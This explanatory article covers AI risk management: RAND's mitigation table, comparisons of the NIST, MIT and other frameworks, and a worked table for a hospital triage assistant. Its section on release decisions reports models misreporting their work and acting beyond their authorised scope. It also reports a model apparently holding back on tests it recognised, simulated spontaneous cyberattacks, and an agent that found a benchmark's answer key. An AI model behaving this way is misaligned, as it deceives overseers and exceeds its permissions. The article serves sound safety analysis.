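# Managing the risks of advanced AI: prevention, human oversight, monitoring, rollback and recovery

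## The four rows of a risk-management table and what RAND's says about AI

Risk management means working out how something could cause harm and arranging measures against it. Some measures work before a harmful event, some during it, and some only after it has done damage. A risk-management table lists the measures available against one hazard by stage, so that a planner can see which stages have protection and which don't.

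Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to suggest drug doses. Testing the system before anyone relies on it is *prevention*, which means stopping a harmful event from occurring. Limiting how fast the infusion pumps can deliver a drug is *severity reduction*, because the hospital sets the limit in advance and it makes an overdose smaller. *Response* is what people do during an incident to stop it, contain it and inform those affected, such as switching the system off and telling the patients. *Recovery* means restoring safe operation and repairing the harm after the incident.

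Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, drew up a table of this kind for AI. They wrote it at RAND, an American policy research organisation, for the US Department of Homeland Security. They call each row a *mitigation dimension*. Lightly condensed, the whole of their AI column is this:

| Mitigation dimension | Entry for AI |
|---|---|
| Reduce the likelihood of occurrence | Develop AI systems that are safe, secure and trustworthy; pause AI development until safety protocols exist |
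| Disrupt the mechanisms leading to risk | Oversee AI to determine its risk in specific contexts; keep humans overseeing AI decisions in high-risk domains; monitor performance after deployment; keep the ability to modify or roll back systems if outcomes are bad |
| Reduce the severity of effects | *(blank)* |
| Enhance response and recovery | Not applicable, "given the uncertainty about potential pathways and outcomes" |

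*Human oversight* is a person's power to understand, approve, override or stop what an AI system decides or does. In the hospital, a pharmacist might have to sign off each dose. A *high-risk domain* is a field, such as medicine or weapons, where a wrong decision can cause death, serious injury or large and lasting harm. *Post-deployment monitoring* means collecting and reviewing data on a system in real use to find failures, misuse and harm. *Rollback* means replacing the running version of a system with an earlier one.

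Willis and colleagues take their list of "trustworthy" qualities from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It includes reliability, security, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness. The pause is a moratorium on training more powerful models, meant to give safety work time to catch up. Determining risk in specific contexts means looking at each field separately, especially nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure and biotechnology.

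### A law about catastrophes

The table comes from an assessment that Congress required in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022 and is now in the U.S. Code under *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The Act orders the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate a study of global catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. It required a first report to Congress within a year and requires another every ten years, with expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years. The department published RAND's assessment in autumn 2024, about two weeks before *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) discussed it on 13 November.

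The Act lists threats from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and "emerging technologies", but does not name AI. Willis and colleagues took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology in their chapter on pandemics. AI therefore has its own column beside five hazards that scientists and planners have studied for much longer.

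The U.S. Code also covers response, in another clause that requires a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs after a catastrophic incident, whatever its cause. The planners must assume that several levels of critical infrastructure are down and state and local governments are barely working. FEMA must then test the strategy in an exercise.

When Willis and colleagues wrote "not applicable" in the AI column, they were referring to recovery from a global catastrophe, not from something like a faulty dosing system in a hospital.

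### Morgan's framework and the solar storm

The four rows go back to a framework for technology-induced risk that M. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University published in a pair of articles. In *Risk assessment*, Morgan (1981) describes four processes that produce a risk. Exposure and effects processes act on nature and human activity and cause some change. Through perception and evaluation, people then form a notion of how risky that change is.

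Willis and colleagues use these processes to look for places to intervene. People can try to keep a hazard from arising. If that fails, they can disrupt the mechanism by which it generates harm. They can also make the effects less severe, and when all else fails they can recover. (The team drew on a second, broader framework for risk governance as well, and elsewhere sorts the same measures by whether they involve technical action, policy or research.)

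Their worked example is a severe solar storm, which can wreck an electric grid:

- **Reduce the likelihood of occurrence.** Stop depending on electricity and use other kinds of energy. No one can prevent the storm itself, so this entry removes what the storm would damage. Willis and colleagues concede that it could cost too much.
- **Disrupt the mechanisms leading to risk.** Harden the equipment or bury it deep underground, or install monitoring and control systems that cut the power automatically on warning of a storm.
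- **Reduce the severity of effects.** Stockpile high-voltage transformers, which take a long time to manufacture, and build small local grids that can run by themselves.
- **Enhance response and recovery.** Stockpile food and supplies, and fund and run effective recovery operations, so that people can hold out until engineers restore the power.

The rows match Morgan's processes only loosely. Willis and colleagues say that giving up electricity and hardening the grid both reduce exposure, and they oddly place food stocks under perception. The rows make better sense as a sequence in time, though the lower boundary is still unclear, because spare transformers and tinned food are both stored before the storm and useful after it.

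The automatic power cut is the entry most similar to anything in the AI column. It detects the danger when the storm is already on its way and puts the system into a safe state before the damage begins. Monitoring an AI system and rolling it back works similarly, which is a good reason to put both in the "disrupt" row, provided that someone notices the fault in time.

### AI beside nuclear war and pandemics

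RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers six hazards, and its table uses the same four rows for each. The nuclear war and pandemic columns are the most useful to compare with the AI column, because nuclear war and many pandemic scenarios also depend on human decisions.

| Mitigation dimension | Nuclear war | Severe pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the likelihood of occurrence | Reduce international tensions; cut the number and power of weapons | Reduce the activities that lead to natural, accidental or deliberate outbreaks; vaccinate against the likeliest threats |
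| Disrupt the mechanisms leading to risk | Strike the enemy's weapons before launch; intercept missiles and aircraft | Address habitat encroachment, unsafe laboratory experiments and misuse of technology |
| Reduce the severity of effects | Civil defence: shelters, evacuation, dispersal of likely targets | Prepare for pandemics; build public confidence in the institutions responsible |
| Enhance response and recovery | Stockpile food and medical supplies; arrange for government to continue | Develop medical countermeasures faster; communicate better with the public |

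The nuclear column is the clearest of the six. Its entries follow a weapon from the political dispute that might lead to its use, through launch and flight, to detonation and the aftermath. The rows overlap more in the pandemic column. The entries for reducing likelihood and for disrupting mechanisms both amount to changing the human activities that start outbreaks, so much of their content could go in either row. Some overlap between rows is therefore normal, even for a hazard with a long history.

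Neither column has a gap, though. Elsewhere in the table, the entry for supervolcanoes comes closest to having one, and it is the reverse of the entry for AI, where all the advice is in the top two rows. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption or disrupt its mechanisms, so the practical advice for volcanoes consists of warnings, evacuation and replacement supplies.

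### Why oversight, monitoring and rollback count as prevention

In their closing chapter, Willis and colleagues class two of the four rows, reducing likelihood and disrupting mechanisms, as preventing the event. They class the other two, reducing severity and improving response and recovery, as reducing its consequences. Under this division, every measure they list for AI, including human oversight, monitoring and rollback, is prevention.

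Measures that act on a system already in use are hard to assign to a single row, because the right row depends on how soon someone notices the fault. If the hospital's pharmacist catches a lethal dose on the screen, oversight has prevented the harm. If the first sign of trouble is a patient in intensive care, and the hospital then restores last month's version of the software, the rollback is part of the response for that patient and prevents only the next overdose.

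The assessment's nuclear chapter defines prevention more narrowly, as reducing the likelihood of war, and groups missile defence with bomb shelters as measures that make a war less destructive. If Willis and colleagues had applied that rule to AI, they would have listed only building trustworthy systems and pausing development as prevention, and classed oversight, monitoring and rollback as measures that limit the damage.

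The study does not discuss the discrepancy, which is small for a study of this breadth but matters more to someone putting the measures in place. A company that files rollback under prevention may never ask who will look after the people harmed before the rollback. It is safer to record whether each measure acts before release, after release but before harm, or after harm. AI can have measures at all three points, whatever the table's rows are called.

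### The blank row and the inapplicable one

Willis and colleagues give no reason for leaving the severity row blank. Their closing chapter covers ways to reduce the consequences of climate change, nuclear war, volcanoes, asteroids and pandemics, but not of AI. The omission is a little surprising, because they write in the same chapter that societal resilience, government capacity and civil defence, none of which appear in the AI column, help against many of the six hazards and possibly all of them.

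RAND does explain why it judges the whole response and recovery dimension inapplicable to AI. AI could lead to a global catastrophe along many undefined pathways, which makes it "impractical, if not infeasible", to review how society might recover.

RAND's wider account of AI explains why it considers the pathways so hard to define. An asteroid or a nuclear weapon does physical damage of a known kind, whereas AI, in RAND's view, has no physical effect of its own but makes other dangers worse. A malicious actor might use it to plan a biological attack, or an AI system with a badly specified goal might mismanage something that people depend on. The catastrophe could be a war, an epidemic or a power grid failure, and its course would depend on human decisions that no one can forecast. How far this unpredictability rules out planning for recovery is a separate question, and it is harder to answer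 for incidents smaller than a global catastrophe.

### The evidence behind the column

Willis and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence for judging how likely an AI catastrophe is or how bad it would be, and little rigorous modelling to make up for the lack. They call the likelihood "deeply uncertain", a technical term for cases in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of events, the probabilities to put into it or the value to place on the outcomes.

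The numbers Willis and colleagues could find were opinions. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. The median was also 5 percent in an identical survey in 2016, and 2 percent in a similar one in 2019. Willis and colleagues treat these results as evidence of how the field sees the risk and as a reason for more research. For hazards understood this poorly, they recommend scenario planning, games and exercises, and strategies that work across many possible futures.

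The team ran its database searches on 11 September 2023, so the rating doesn't reflect anything AI systems did in 2025 or 2026. The column is a fair record of what careful analysts could support at the time, but it is weak evidence about which measures are available now.

The assessment contradicts itself about technical measures. The AI chapter describes countless technical mitigations, from ordinary cybersecurity to new methods of training, testing and verification, but the closing chapter states that technical and logistical options exist for every hazard except catastrophic risk from AI. The most likely explanation is that the closing chapter counts only ready and proven solutions, since it describes technical approaches as most relevant where solutions are readily available. If so, the measures in the AI column are worth taking, but no one has shown that they would work against a catastrophe.

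This matters most for monitoring. Willis and colleagues call monitoring critical, but say in the same sentence that how to do it, and how to detect performance problems at all, "are open questions". Elsewhere in the chapter, they explain that some errors appear only when a system is used in real conditions, and that large models are so opaque that people struggle to diagnose failures or even know that an attack has occurred. Errors are also hard to repair. Developers can patch ordinary software, but correcting an AI model probably means retraining it, which takes time and money and can hide the error instead of removing it.

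The other measures in the "disrupt" row depend on someone noticing the failure. An overseer can overrule only the decisions that look wrong, and an operator has no reason to restore an old version until something shows that the new one has failed. They may also notice too late. Willis and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of a fault in new software that nobody had caught before it went live. They imagine AI failures in financial markets moving so fast that people could not correct them or roll them back before losses grew large.

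## Filling in the table for a particular system

Willis and colleagues at RAND wrote a single column for all of AI. A hospital or company needs a table for one system, and because it knows that system's users and purpose, it can fill in rows that RAND could not.

The work starts with a list of what could go wrong. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) gives public bodies a procedure for this:

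1. Form a team that includes technical staff, lawyers, experts in the field and end users, ideally under one identifiable person.
2. Write down as many harmful scenarios as possible, however unlikely, under nine headings that run from financial loss to harm to people and the environment.
3. Score each scenario's likelihood from 1 (under 5 percent) to 5 (over 80 percent) and its impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), then multiply the two.
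4. Compare the result with the organisation's *risk appetite*, the amount of risk its leaders have agreed to bear.
5. Choose a treatment: avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it to someone better placed to manage it, or accept it.
6. Record the measures and their owners, and repeat the exercise as the system and its use change.

Multiplying the scores helps a team decide which risks to treat first, but it can mislead. A rare catastrophe (1 × 5) and a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) both score 5. The lowest likelihood band also covers everything under 5 percent, so a one-in-25 chance of a death gets the same score as a one-in-a-million chance. The toolkit allows weights, which can correct for some of this. For a risk that could kill someone, it is safer to look for measures at every stage, whatever its score.

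The four treatments don't separate the stages either. "Limiting" a risk could mean testing before release or emergency response afterwards. The UK government describes a clear response plan as an "important but often overlooked option", which is unsurprising, because a team can choose a treatment for every risk without writing a response plan. A table with a row for each stage shows when the plan is missing.

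### Four frameworks compared

Few teams start from a blank page. Most borrow a published framework, and their choice affects which gaps they will notice.

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its central part, *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles and culture. *Map* establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and whether to go ahead with it. *Measure* covers testing and tracking, and *Manage* covers how the organisation responds to the risks it has found. A revision is in progress.

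Manage has 13 subcategories, each worded as something that ought to be in place. Four of them matter most for a system already in use:

- **Manage 2.3:** procedures to "respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk".
- **Manage 2.4:** mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use", with responsibilities "assigned and understood".
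- **Manage 4.1:** monitoring plans that include "appeal and override, decommissioning, incident response, recovery, and change management".
- **Manage 4.3:** processes for "tracking, responding to, and recovering from incidents and errors", and communication with the communities affected.

A planner who works through this list is unlikely to forget recovery, which appears in three of the four items. Timing is easier to miss, because Manage 4.1 lists override, which can stop a harm, alongside recovery, which comes after one. NIST also leaves each organisation to decide how to do these things and how fast.

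In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) built the AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy at MIT from 831 measures recommended in 13 documents that governments, standards bodies and researchers published between 2023 and 2025. They grouped the measures from four documents, then tested the grouping on further documents and revised it, three times in all. The taxonomy has four categories (governance, technical, operational and transparency measures) and 23 subcategories, with 16 measures left over.

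The MIT AI Risk Initiative team also tried sorting measures by stage of risk management, by the actor responsible and by the risk addressed. It settled on a mixture of life-cycle stage and whether a measure targets the technology or people's behaviour. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the team's July account of the project, says the other schemes could be useful too. The team's choice has a drawback for a table like RAND's, because response and recovery share one subcategory and severity reduction has none of its own.

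In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort safeguards into layers. They call this approach *defence-in-depth*, which means using several independent safeguards so that when one fails, another may still prevent the harm. They compare the safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection. The technical layers are methods for developing a safer model, methods for monitoring and controlling it in use, and tools for tracking models and AI-generated content in the wider world. Organisational and societal measures surround them. According to the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers were already adopting the approach in late 2025. A table organised by these layers shows how many safeguards must fail before someone gets hurt, but only if the layers fail independently.

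*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) uses the same layered model. Casper and Mindermann were lead writers for a group of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 edition covered risk assessment, development, and control of systems in use. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience because the growth in misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Societal resilience is close to the part of the table that RAND left unfilled.

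The main document is a research agenda, so a hospital will find few ready-made measures in it. A more practical companion report covers *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or using websites. It divides the work under each of ten principles among developers, deployers and others.

### One measure in four places

Rollback shows how much the frameworks differ.

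| Framework | Sorts measures by | Where rollback belongs | What a planner may overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Function within the organisation | "Supersede" in Manage 2.4; recovery and change management in 4.1 | When each measure acts |
| MIT taxonomy (Saeri and colleagues) | Life-cycle stage, and technical or human target | Incident response and recovery | Rollback before anyone is harmed; severity reduction |
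| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Layer of defence | No entry among its 17 technical safeguards; closest to post-deployment monitoring | How to bring a failed system back into service |
| Singapore Consensus (Casper and Mindermann) | Research area and, for agents, who must act | Restoring an agent's memory; reversing its actions | Ready-made measures for systems that are not agents |

The MIT placement comes from *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's online version of the taxonomy. It lists emergency shutdown and rollback as examples of incident response and recovery. RAND counted the same measure as prevention.

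Both can be right, because the category depends on when the rollback happens. Suppose a hospital installs a new version of an AI system that orders its patient queue. If a test on old records shows that the new version misreads a common abbreviation, and staff restore the previous version before the new one has handled a patient, the rollback is prevention. If they discover the fault when the new version is already sending sick people to the back of the queue, the same rollback is response. If they instead switch the system off at once, work on paper for two days and then reinstall the old version to resume normal service, reinstalling it is recovery.

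A planner should enter rollback separately for each situation in which the hospital would use it, because the owner, the trigger and the time available differ even though the software operation is the same. An engineer can carry out the recovery rollback in office hours, but the response rollback may have to work within minutes at night.

Restoring an earlier version of an agent does not unsend an email or bring back a deleted file. Casper and Mindermann say that agent developers should build memory checkpoints that make rollback possible, while whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs must reverse its effects there when necessary.

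### What MIT's counts show

Saeri and colleagues counted how many of the 831 measures fell into each subcategory and how many of the 13 documents contained at least one measure from it. *Staged deployment* here means releasing a system to a few users and widening access only after further checks.

| Subcategory | Measures | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
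| Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 9 |
| Incident response and recovery | 30 | 9 |
| Staged deployment | 8 | 5 |

These numbers show only how often the documents recommend a measure. Saeri and colleagues did not evaluate how well the measures work, what they cost or how they interact, and they warn that a count may not reflect a measure's importance or how many organisations have adopted it.

The counts are an imperfect record even of advice, because they depend on how finely each document divides its recommendations. Two government documents, NIST's profile for generative AI and the UK's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, supplied 373 of the 831 measures, or 45 percent. The number of documents that recommend each kind of measure is probably a better guide. Monitoring and incident response each appear in nine documents, although their counts are 50 and 30. Staged deployment may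 have a low count partly because it is a simple idea that is hard to divide into dozens of entries. The documents also concentrate on the most capable general-purpose systems, so a hospital's priorities could reasonably differ.

The actions organisations take after an incident look rather different. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract and label the actions described in 9,705 news articles about AI incidents. They found actions in 6,893 articles and assigned 23,994 labels. About 40 percent of the labels fell outside MIT's original subcategories, so the team added four categories to cover most of these: restricting or withdrawing systems, legal enforcement, financial remedies, and "avoidance and denial".

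The difference is probably smaller than it looks. MIT's list already included shutdown and rollback, so part of the category for withdrawing systems is not new. Popchanovska and colleagues also counted articles, which gives widely reported incidents more weight. They relied heavily on the model and manually checked samples. When Saeri and colleagues tried using language models for extraction, the models omitted some measures and invented others. Despite its title, the 2026 study does not test what works either. For example, denying responsibility may limit a company's liability without helping the person harmed.

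Bengio and colleagues also find limited evidence on how well safeguards perform across varied real-world conditions. An organisation cannot assume that a commonly recommended measure will work in its own setting, so its table needs a column for evidence it can gather itself.

### A table for a triage assistant

This example and its numbers are invented. A hospital emergency department sees 200 patients a day. An AI assistant reads the intake notes and suggests a rank from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can safely wait), which a nurse confirms or changes. The *developer* (the organisation that builds the model) is a software company, and the *deployer* (the organisation that uses it) is the hospital.

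The table covers one hazard, in which the assistant ranks a seriously ill patient 4 or 5, the nurse agrees, and the patient gets worse in the waiting room. Other hazards, such as leaked records or a biased ranking, would need their own tables.

| Row | Measure | Owner | Trigger for action | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention, before release | Run each new version on 20,000 past visits, then for two weeks on live patients without showing staff its ranks | Clinical safety lead | The developer offers a new version, or the hospital changes its intake form | On past visits it misses no more seriously ill patients than the nurses did, with separate results for children |
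| Prevention, in use: human oversight | A second nurse must agree before a patient with a listed warning sign, such as chest pain, gets a 4 or 5 | Nurse in charge of the shift | A warning sign appears beside a suggested rank of 4 or 5 | Trainers plant wrong ranks in practice cases each month, and nurses correct at least nine in ten |
| Prevention, in use: monitoring and rollback | Count the ranks every day; restore the previous version if they shift suddenly | Quality analyst, with authority to order the rollback | Half or more of a day's patients rank 4 or 5, against a usual 40 percent | In a test with a deliberate fault, the analyst sees the shift and restores the old version the same day |
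| Severity reduction | Check every waiting patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure every 30 minutes, whatever the rank | Waiting-room nurse | 30 minutes have passed since the last check | Time stamps show at least 95 percent of checks on time, including on the busiest nights |
| Response | Switch the assistant off, rank everyone waiting again on paper, and inform the developer and affected patients | Senior doctor on duty, with a named deputy | Four patients ranked 4 or 5 in one week need intensive care, or one clear case of serious harm from a wrong rank | In an unannounced night drill, staff re-rank a full waiting room within 20 minutes |
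| Recovery | Restore the last good version and test it; review every patient whom the faulty version ranked low and arrange any care they need | IT lead for the software; medical director for the patients | The senior doctor declares the incident contained | The restored version reproduces its old ranks on stored cases; an outside reviewer rereads 50 records and finds no missed patient |

The paper ranking follows another NIST subcategory, Manage 2.1, under which an organisation considers workable non-AI alternatives. The ranking will help only if the nurses still practise it.

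The triggers take the most thought. If 80 patients a day, or 560 a week, rank 4 or 5, and one in 500 of them needs intensive care even when the assistant is working normally, the hospital should expect about 1.1 such cases a week. If the cases are independent, a trigger of four cases a week would go off by chance in about 3 percent of weeks, or once every eight or nine months. A trigger of two would go off in 31 percent of weeks, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

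With the higher threshold, a real fault takes longer to detect. A fault that tripled the rate would produce about 3.4 cases a week but reach the threshold of four in only 43 percent of weeks, so it would typically run for two or three weeks before the count revealed it. The response row therefore also has a trigger for a single clear case, and the monitoring row relies on a faster sign, the daily share of low ranks. If the mix of patients stays the same, chance will push that share from 40 to 50 percent on only about one day a year, and the analyst can see the rise that evening. But a fault that affects only a small group, such as young people having strokes, would hardly change the daily share.

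### Common mistakes

The most common weakness in a finished table is a measure without an owner. "The hospital and the developer will roll back if necessary" names two organisations but no person. The developer may host the software and have deleted the old version, while only the hospital can see that patients are coming to harm. NIST recommends that an organisation assign responsibilities (Manage 2.4), document roles and lines of communication (Govern 2.1), and have contingency plans for failures in high-risk systems from outside suppliers (Govern 6.2). The owner also needs the power to act. If the analyst has to wait for a committee to approve a rollback, the committee is the real owner, and it won't be available in the middle of the night.

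A precise trigger is unusable if staff cannot observe what it depends on in time. For example, to apply the trigger "withdraw the assistant if its accuracy falls below 95 percent", staff would need to judge whether the assistant ranked patients correctly. That requires knowing how ill the patient really was, which staff learn hours later, or never if the patient goes home and then to another hospital. A usable trigger is something a particular person will see during ordinary work, such as a number on a screen, a clock or a call from the developer. If there is no such sign, it is better to say so. NIST asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1).

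A reader can't tell what an empty row means. It may be that no measure exists, that nobody has looked for one, or that the hospital's leaders have accepted the risk. The UK government treats acceptance as a legitimate choice for a risk within the organisation's tolerance, so the fix may be to add a sentence that gives the reason, the person who accepted the risk and the date of the next review.

Filling the row with a measure that belongs elsewhere is worse than leaving it empty, because it hides the gap. A team that writes "continuous monitoring" under severity reduction has filled the cell but still has no way to limit the harm to a patient whom monitoring misses. The team can catch this mistake by going down the table and asking what each entry would do for someone whom the measures in all the rows above had failed to protect.

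## Preventing harm before release

The first row of RAND's AI column has two entries, trustworthy systems and a pause. A developer faces both whenever it has finished a model with some known faults and must decide whether to release it, restrict it or hold it back.

Developers begin making a model trustworthy during training. They remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests and follow its instructions, and add filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. Each step leaves some faults, and fixing one can worsen another, so developers need a way to decide when a model is good enough.

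### How a release decision works

A developer should set its thresholds before it sees any results, because a team that has spent months on a model will be tempted to accept whatever score it gets. Most published thresholds are capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found such thresholds in nine of 12 developers' policies. OpenAI has two levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

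Thresholds for behaviour are rarer. xAI will release a model only if it answers less than 5 percent of restricted biology and chemistry queries and has a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test of honesty. Both thresholds are precise, but a model could meet the second while being dishonest 49 percent of the time on the test.

When testing for dangerous capabilities, developers try to find the most a model can do, since an attacker will try to do the same. According to METR, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and best tools available, and still treats the result as a lower bound. Microsoft tests during initial training, after it and before release, then at least every six months, because better tools can make an old model more capable. To test behaviour, developers give the model a simulated job and count how often it oversteps its limits.

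The developer then compares the results with those of the previous model, whose behaviour in real use it already knows. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, based partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. Such a comparison can show whether behaviour has got worse, but a more capable model may still be too dangerous even if it behaves no worse than the last one.

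A developer can restrict who has access to a model instead of releasing it to everyone or withholding it entirely. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, which means it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI delayed its release for more safety testing and then gave selected organisations access first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

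A deployer can follow the same steps, though it has less information. The hospital can't inspect how the supplier trained the triage assistant, but it can test an update on records of past visits and refuse it if it does badly.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization": it pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

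An unauthorised action is worse when the AI also misreports it, because a user who gets an accurate account can at least try to undo the action.

The model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. One plausible explanation is that a model that has learned to persist past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. OpenAI said it would investigate the root cause.

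The public accounts do not identify who made the decision. Under the OpenAI policy that METR reviewed, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The staff who raised the concerns could advise against release but could not veto it.

Neither fault falls within the three kinds of capability the policy tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was applying a different standard, which Jain called an "extremely high bar" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain did not quantify this standard, so outsiders cannot check whether the next model meets it.

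The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI evidently tolerates some worsening, but it hasn't explained how much.

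With this decision, OpenAI gave up an October launch and a new product to show at its developer conference the next day. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the successor came out on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned. The reports don't include an estimate of lost revenue. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI also planned to reuse the base model, the product of the initial training. The episode is good evidence that a leading developer will withhold a finished model because of how it behaves, but weaker evidence of what the same developer would do if the delay were a year.

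### Why tests miss failures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) concludes that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in real use. GPT-6 Astra shows how much the assessment of a model depends on the choice of test.

On the day OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a study of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had reported that the model respected security boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

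Both results can be correct, because OpenAI simulated its own internal work, while the institute's scenarios included opportunities for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the institute stressed that it had attacked no real systems. Neither set of tests measured behaviour in real use, and a developer that had run only one set would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the scenarios in the other.

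Even a realistic test can miss rare failures. If a model completes *n* independent tasks without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With 54,000 tasks, that limit is one in 18,000. If customers gave the model ten million tasks a day, it could still fail more than 500 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the customers' tasks, which is uncertain.

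No one can list every use of a general-purpose model, so testers cannot write tests for all of them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that most AI risk standards were written when AI systems were narrower. They describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, and say that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

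Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. This may explain why OpenAI's own tests showed little progress in biology between the two models, whereas an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the newer model noticed OpenAI's tests and held back. This is unproven, since differences between the tests could also explain the gap, but a developer that cannot rule it out should not treat a low score as reassuring.

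Sometimes a model finds a way to avoid doing the task. During a training run on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was supposed to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a public test of how well agents find obscure information. It then downloaded the test's questions and scoring program and searched them for the answer. If this had been an evaluation, a correct answer would have shown only that the agent could find the answer key.

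Testing is still worth doing, since OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra's faults. The limits of testing matter most when a test finds nothing. One sensible policy is to treat an inconclusive result as a warning. In 2025, for example, three leading developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

### What developers promise about halting

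A threshold is of little use unless the developer will stop when a model crosses it. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 policies, and for halting development in eight. Six developers had both kinds, and Cohere had neither. The wording that METR collected varies a good deal:

| Developer | Condition for a halt | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | It identifies a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | Development and deployment |
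| Meta | The model would uniquely enable a potentially catastrophic threat, and mitigation fails | Development; a lower level of risk blocks release |
| G42 | It cannot reach the required level of protection | Weak security pauses development; weak deployment safeguards restrict deployment |
| OpenAI | A model reaches Critical capability before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Development |
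| Amazon | A model crosses a critical threshold, and safeguards prove inadequate in tests | Deployment |
| NVIDIA | "When necessary" | Development |

NVIDIA's condition could justify any decision. The others are better, but they depend largely on the developer judging its own safeguards inadequate, and the developer loses money by stopping.

Developers can also change their commitments. METR's December 2025 review quotes Anthropic's commitment to pause training if a model became too capable for the company's security measures. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

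Laws and official codes put some pressure on developers to keep these promises. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but they write the framework themselves. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter on this point, because its signatories agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable.

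### The training pause of September 2026

A model running inside a company can cause harm even if the company withholds it from release. Many of the publicly known security incidents of 2026, including the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, involved internal OpenAI models that the company never planned to release.

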